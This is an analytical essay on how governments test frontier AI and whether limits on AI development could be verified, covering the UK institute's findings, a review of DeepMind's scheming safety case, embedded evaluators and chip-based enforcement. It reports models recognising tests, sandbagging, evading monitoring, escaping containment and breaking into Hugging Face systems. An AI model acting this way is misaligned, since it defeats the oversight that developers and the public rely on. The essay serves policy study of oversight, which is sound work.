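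The institute's judgement on self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, is harder to score. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on simplified tests of the necessary skills had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it thought an attempt was still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

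Seven months later, OpenAI models in an internal test got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A self-replicating model would have to do both, but it would also have to copy its own very large files and find enough computing power to run them. The incident therefore makes the December judgement look out of date by the following summer, but it doesn't prove that the judgement was wrong when the institute made it. The institute attached no number or date to "unlikely", so almost nothing that happened in 2026 could have counted clearly against it. If the institute had made a series of forecasts with both, such as a 5% chance by the end of 2026, anyone could check whether events happened about as often as it predicted.

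The institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for one kind of biological misuse, the time its experts needed to do so rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and hidden this roughly fortyfold improvement. Needing seven hours might stop an impulsive amateur but is unlikely to stop a well-funded group, and the measurement doesn't establish which of them a government should worry about.

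### Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in use

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The report is not fully independent of the British institute, which provided its secretariat and has Bengio on its advisory board, but the institute tests models itself and so has little reason to want testing to seem less reliable.

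A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of models would do something dangerous in use, a test catches 90% of those, and safe models always pass. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is then:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 2.4%

Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and the chance that a model is dangerous after passing rises to about 12%. A failed test would still be as alarming as before, so only a pass becomes less reliable. Testers also can't easily measure how many models recognised the test, because a model that did may give no sign of it.

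Tests can overstate the danger a model poses, because a practice network that nobody monitors for intruders is easier to attack than a bank's. They can also understate it, because customers may connect the model to tools, private data and other models that the testers never tried.

Some of the most serious behaviour has also happened inside AI companies, where outside testers seldom look. These testers have mostly examined models before release, through the kind of access customers have. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such testing provides limited scrutiny of risks inside the companies, where agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) have evaded monitoring and escaped from the closed environments meant to contain them. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test at the time. Even an excellent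 government programme of pre-release tests for customers' use could have missed that danger.

The incidents of summer 2026 led to several investigations. The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI reported on them in September. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it relies on what companies and investigators disclose and has no power to inspect laboratories. The British government set aside £40m in its autumn Budget for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments*.

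AI models are also hard to assess because companies replace their best ones every few months, whereas a tram's appraisers can be sure that the tram won't change much between the forecast and the opening. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined. It also reports complaints that developers give evaluators extremely little time. An institute may have to rely on whatever it can measure in a few days, because more careful work might not be finished before the release.

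### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers who have time can examine a developer's whole argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended, a behaviour known as scheming. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have at least basic situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what it is and what is going on around it.
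2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of these abilities, so it lacked at least one of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers could check the logic, the cited literature and the published test results, but not much about the system or how the company would use it.

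For example, the safety case covered "internal deployment" without specifying which teams would use the model or how anyone would oversee it. Use by a small research group would pose much less risk than use across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Gmail and Search. The reviewers also could not tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. Engineers normally start by listing the ways a system could cause harm, but the reviewers saw no such hazard analysis. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

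The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had occurred without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. Both were accidents, but if ordinary controls can miss honest mistakes of that size, a scheming model might only need to do something that looks like an honest mistake. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

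The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacked the abilities it would need in use. Two of the reviewers also tried to express the strength of the evidence in numbers. They said the exercise helped them think, though the results were not directly useful, and the reviewers decided that the inputs were too subjective to publish.

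They also pointed out that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging could seriously weaken an argument that relies on the model lacking two abilities. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if half of the errors come from a model that sandbags on both, the chance is at least 5%. WASH-1400's engineers had the same difficulty with failures that shared a cause. A poor score on the awareness tests can't rule out sandbagging, because a model that sandbags would have some situational awareness and could be hiding it.

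The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural wish to confirm its own argument. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or only published it as research. They also praised the company for publishing its reasoning and tests, which few developers had done in such detail. The strongest criticism, that the documents left out much about the system and its use, doesn't depend on the standard the reviewers chose.

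The reviewers' paper came out in April 2026, months after Google had released a more capable successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They spent much of their time reconstructing what Google presumably already knew. With full cooperation, they could have asked for the missing documents at the start and might have rejected the argument within weeks.

### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it gives governments access and flexibility that a legal demand might not. According to CAISI, developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and can adapt quickly as the technology changes. Companies also benefit, since government experts may find a weakness before a criminal does. The ozone panel worked well partly because companies gained from sending their best engineers. A developer that expects a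 fine for every weakness will probably assign lawyers, rather than engineers, to deal with the testers.

Testing before every release could also delay useful products. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. The British government has preferred to regulate most AI where people use it, such as in medicine or banking, through regulators who already know those fields. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's role as building evidence of the risks to inform government decisions, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

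The obvious weakness is that companies can refuse testing. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this at a summit the previous November. Access has since improved, but developers with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse, so a voluntary system will tend to cover the most cooperative companies, just as Australia's trial covered vendors who volunteered.

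The possibility of refusal can also affect tests of companies that do take part, because an institute that embarrasses a developer this year may need early access to its next model next year. No public evidence shows that the British institute has softened a finding for this reason, but surveys of evaluators suggest that such pressure is common in contract research. The government has other reasons to stay on good terms with these companies. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the government's new biosecurity programme up to £200m in credits for using their models, according to CNA.

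In September 2026, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that the institute had no statutory power, and that regulators could not test a system before release or block it if the risks were unacceptable (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). This criticism applies even if every company grants access, because a company can still ignore the results.

Governments also depend on one another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint tests by an international network of institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In 2025 Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. The researchers consider evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement and publish freely, have the means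 to run and repeat their tests, and can keep doing so over time. When access is voluntary, the last two conditions depend partly on the company providing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One proposal is to put outside evaluators in the developers' offices, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. They recommend giving evaluators access similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors. On-site evaluators can read internal messages, question engineers and check whether anyone responds to monitoring alarms.

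Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, has carried out two early trials. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

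Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have since promised to allow embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluators to stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. Serious problems would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if nobody dealt with them.

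Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators who work inside a company on its terms may come to serve its needs, and they report that tensions over publishing findings had already appeared. They work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in a wider market for it, but their argument about working on a company's terms is still sound. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a good evaluator can find real faults under those conditions, but not what would happen if the findings threatened a valuable launch.

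### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding and said he would name someone to oversee it.

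Charnock and colleagues found that weak internal controls had allowed agents to escape, so it is useful for an auditor to check whether a company follows its own rules. But an auditor who checks only compliance won't discover that the rules are too lax. A public promise also makes it more embarrassing for a company to dismiss an auditor who finds something wrong. A company that can quietly replace its auditor has little to fear from a bad report, so how much the accord adds will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether they can publish.

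Some American states have gone further. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California will certify independent verification organisations but won't require any company to use one. A bill in Congress would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. A company couldn't refuse a compulsory assessment, but it might still be able to pick the most lenient licensed assessor.

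### A regulator separate from the institute

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a much stronger system in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants a new regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban a release. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether a model met it.

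The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including a lack of legal powers to access models and no duty to report incidents or near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially valuable. The American nuclear regulator learned a great deal from thousands of routine incident reports, but people outside the AI companies mostly hear about incidents that the companies choose to disclose or that harm outsiders.

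Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This would avoid the problem in Australia's trial, where nobody had set an acceptable error rate. It would also let the institute keep working closely with developers, because the regulator would handle any punishment. Developers might not find this very reassuring, since the regulator would probably base its decisions on the institute's findings. Legal powers of access would make their reluctance to cooperate matter less.

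The regulator would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more than governments do. Its powers over training would have limited reach, since most leading developers train their models outside Britain. It could stop a company from offering an American model to British customers, but not prevent an incident in a Californian laboratory from spreading over the internet. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might face stricter rules than its rivals and so have a reason to move work abroad.

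The committee wants an international convention for this reason, but insists negotiations should not delay a British law. Burnham has emphasised an international agreement more. In IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he proposes that independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks, and offers the institute's help in evaluating the companies' models. He hopes world leaders will agree to this and other safeguards in Manchester in November 2027. At the rate the institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double about two and a half times in the year before that meeting.

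## Studies of whether limits on AI development could be enforced

Burnham wants world leaders to sign an agreement called the Manchester Compact at that meeting. It is one of several plans from the second half of 2026 to slow or supervise AI development. The plans have different requirements, and some would be much easier to check than others, although a common objection is that nobody could enforce them.

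### What each plan would require someone to check

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. More than 1,300 employees wanted the American government to be able to "pace" this research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter asked for "technical and governance tools", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, but it set no limit, so there was nothing yet to check. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

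In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He called the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared an international speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, and thought such a limit was on the edge of what was possible. The comparison makes the limit look easier to verify than it would be, because satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI system is doing research looks from outside like any other busy data centre.

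In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles, including risk assessments and a speed limit. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

The wait would matter more as AI research speeds up. If a company needed 180 days to develop each new generation of models, a 90-day wait would cut its output from two generations a year to about 1.4. If it needed only 30 days, the same wait would cut its output from 12 generations a year to three, while a 14-day wait would still allow about eight. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. To enforce the wait, an inspector would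 have to know when the company finished training the model and what its staff used it for afterwards.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the Manchester Compact's four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers, and AI should benefit the public. None of these limits how fast companies may develop AI. An inspector could find out whether a company had hidden an incident or turned the experts away. But nobody has a reliable test of whether people could still control a much more capable model, and there is no agreed measure of public benefit. The British institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December.

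The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no limit on development. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reporting channel needs little verification, but the military promise would be very hard to verify because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what the software chose.

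### The Gladstone report

In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned a study of AI risks from Gladstone AI. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded to write such reports and brief officials. Gladstone published the study, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in March 2024. The department had asked for a plan to make advanced AI safer and more secure, which is a different task from assessing whether such a plan would work.

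Gladstone's team talked to more than 200 people, including executives at AI companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) summarises the plan, in which the government would start with interim safeguards such as export controls, use the time gained to build its own expertise, create a regulatory agency, and finally extend the rules to other countries. The agency would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model.

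The plan did have a standard for comparing controls, the "AI breakout timeline". This is the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. A simple version is:

Breakout time = operations needed / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose the system needs 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip managed in 2024.

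| Chips | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

If export controls keep a rival to 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, they delay it by about 260 days. This estimate is more useful than calling a control "feasible", because an official can judge whether 260 days is enough. But the estimate goes out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, the rival would need only 36 days to match the original system with 10,000 chips. The estimate also assumes that the rival has to train its own model, which it could avoid by stealing the finished one.

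The main objection to Gladstone's method is that interviews are weak evidence about enforcement. The two hundred experts could explain what worried them and which controls they would try, but none had run a licensing system for AI training, because no such system existed. Critics at the time focused on politics instead. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ceiling on computing power. He has been right so far, but that is not evidence about whether the ceiling could work.

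Gladstone had some stake in the answer, since its business was advising governments on AI dangers, and Mark Beall left around the time of publication to run a political group campaigning for AI safety. The case that the State Department wanted this result is weaker, because the title page carries a disclaimer that the views are not the department's, and the government did not carry out most of the plan.

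### Other official and independent work

The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers surveyed ways to verify what AI developers are doing, including protection for whistleblowers, in a short brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). They concluded that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks. They also noted that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which gives inspectors an obvious place to start counting chips. They did not test any of the options.

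In 2025 four researchers, two of whom worked at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed attaching a monitoring processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof case. The processor would check that the chip was following agreed rules without revealing the chip owner's secrets. The researchers described a design and listed the remaining problems. Their work is evidence that the idea is coherent, but not yet that the device would survive an attack by a hostile government. Governments may also have unpublished studies, because intelligence agencies are interested in chip smuggling and how to detect it.

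Two independent studies look at enforcement in more detail. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, examines how certain each side would have to be that the other was complying with several possible agreements. It concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would need heavy investment in new equipment. In another 2025 study, RAND researchers identified six largely separate ways to check large AI projects, some using chips or attached devices and others using people. They thought the combination could eventually work, but warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the parts.

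Although the two studies sound different, both predict that verification will become possible after more work, so a politician could honestly cite either one for a "yes" or a "not yet". The 1958 Geneva experts also left room for both answers when they relaxed their standard to make a monitoring network feasible.

### How inspectors could check a limit

| Method | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
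|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | In use for export controls | Smuggling |
| Locating chips | Software exists, but customers choose whether to install it | Does not reveal who is using the chip |
| Reporting large training runs | Required in the European Union | Relies on honest reports |
| Inspecting data centres | Early trials inside American companies | No arrangement between rival countries |
| Rerunning part of a training run | Small experiments | Covers only the runs a company admits to |
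| Monitors attached to chips | Designs and early prototypes | Unproven against a determined government |

Few companies make AI chips, which makes counting them seem easy, but inspectors would need to find nearly all of them. If the world had ten million chips and inspectors accounted for 98%, the missing 200,000 could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The chips went to many buyers, so nobody could have used them all for one project. Still, the range is so wide that the estimate would be nearly useless for enforcing a limit of 100,000 chips.

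A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built software of this kind by December 2025. The method works only if the owner can't copy the chip's secret key to another machine. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. A location check alone could not enforce that rule, because it doesn't show who is renting the chip.

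Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to tell the European Commission when they use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Inspectors can partly check these reports from outside, because a site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. But they can't tell from satellite pictures and power bills whether a company is training a new model or serving millions of customers.

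Inspectors inside the building could do better. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors choose 100 chips at random and can tell what each is doing, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of these (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Random checks can therefore be very effective, but only in data centres that inspectors know about and can enter.

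The inspectors also have to work out what a computation was for. One method is to make the company save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with the data and code. The inspector reruns a random stretch on a trusted machine and checks that the result closely matches the next saved copy. Rerunning 1% of the training takes about 1% as much computation as the original. The check can expose a false account of a declared run, but the company would still have to show that its other chips were not doing a secret run.

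Some chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running. Engineers designed this feature to protect customers from the company that owns the data centre, so they did not expect it to withstand a skilled attacker with unlimited physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys from protected servers, and could then fake statements about attached Nvidia chips. A government breaking a treaty would own the data centre and could spend much more on an attack.

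These methods also suit the older proposals better than the newer ones. Gladstone's ceiling on computing power applied to training, which needs thousands of chips working closely together for weeks, while Amodei's waiting period applies to how a company uses a finished model. An AI agent writing code for a bank uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for the next Claude. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the code, which is what a company most wants to protect. A law that exempted safety research would be even harder to enforce, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

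Embedded evaluators are probably the best available method of enforcing limits on AI development, at least within one country. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to hide. If companies that volunteered for inspection withhold access, Chinese inspectors in California and American inspectors in Hangzhou are unlikely to see much more.

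### Who gains from each answer

Anthropic wants limits that it can accept and that its rivals must also obey. Trump's adviser David Sacks, who has his own interests as an investor in technology companies, has accused its leaders of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda", according to To Vima. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, of the non-profit LawAI, made a more specific complaint after the November essay. He said Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If he is right, the company's spending on lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than the essays of its chief executive, Amodei, although he has promised to campaign for the stronger rules.

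Chhabra (2025) argued for tighter export controls in Senate testimony for Anthropic, saying that access to advanced chips is the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. If chips matter that much, the United States could slow down somewhat and use the controls to stay ahead, which weakens the argument that any American slowdown would give China the lead. Amodei accepts part of this, since he thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

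Chip makers lose sales if governments limit computing power. In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building "kill switches" into chips, saying that hackers could use them too. This is a serious technical objection even though it suits the company. Nvidia also had to worry about its Chinese customers, because Chinese regulators had summoned it the week before over suspected tracking features in its chips.

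Governments favour the answer on whether AI limits could be enforced that suits their position in the race. Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's development. Chip controls help inspectors by keeping advanced chips in fewer places, but they also make China less willing to cooperate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the latest American restrictions would strain relations that had only just improved.

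Campaigners for a pause in AI development need verification to look achievable, because few people would support a treaty that only honest countries obeyed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that new tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, and cites nuclear agreements as the precedent. The nuclear record is less encouraging than the paper suggests, because better detection did not bring a complete test ban into force.

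### Testing an optimistic claim

The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. It thinks the American government could already make American companies pace frontier AI with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The claim covers only one country, so it avoids the hardest problems of verification.

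The best comparison is the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026, which showed that it could act quickly against a few well-known companies. It has not shown that it could control whether a company trains a model early or uses one for research, which are harder to detect than a public release because only insiders may know about them.

A capability limit would also require a reliable way to measure capability. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the same project, argued in November that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so they expect case-by-case regulation to fail. Their argument is a problem for the project's own definition of pacing. The government could limit computing power instead, but that would restrict some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power to train.

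A reader of the project's post objected that no law lets anyone impose such limits. Existing emergency or export powers might cover some of them, but companies could challenge the use of those powers in court, and passing a new law would take considerable preparation. The claim that such limits could be enforced is plausible for a short halt to large training runs at a few companies, but much weaker for a lasting limit on research inside those companies.

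### Testing a pessimistic claim

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a pause, and only the first has much to do with whether one is feasible. How well it supports that claim depends on which pause he means. Mowshowitz takes him to mean an American pause that China doesn't join. Calling that infeasible would be much easier to defend than claiming that no joint, inspected pause could ever work.

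Anthropic itself had treated this as an open question in June, when Scientific American reported that the company planned to spend months working out with governments and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice. The November essay's remark about a pause cites no study that settled the question, although a slowdown and a complete pause are different policies.

A pause would be easier to verify than Amodei's waiting period in one respect. If countries banned all large training runs, any such run would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to know what anyone later did with the model. They would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, because the same chips would still be used to serve customers. A pause might also be harder to sustain, because the temptation to cheat would be greater if one secret run could put a country ahead of everyone who had stopped.

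Amodei could still be right that governments won't agree to a pause. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told reporters that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US and China had not publicly defined an "incident" for their hotline. But this is evidence of political unwillingness, which can change faster than technology. Amodei has no special expertise in predicting what Trump or Xi will accept, and his company would lose a great deal from a pause.

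Political and technical obstacles can also reinforce each other. If governments assume that limits are impossible to verify, they have little reason to pay for research that might make verification possible. Chemical companies were similarly slow to find substitutes for CFCs while they were warning about the cost of giving up CFCs. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures now, so that the two governments could make a deal if they later want one.

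Governments could learn much more from a practical trial than from more interviews. They could pay one team to hide a banned training run among the normal work of a large data centre and another to look for it, then publish how often the inspectors found it and how often they wrongly accused an operator. The trial would not find hidden data centres or make Trump and Xi want a treaty, but it would give negotiators an error rate to discuss, which none of the studies described here can yet provide.
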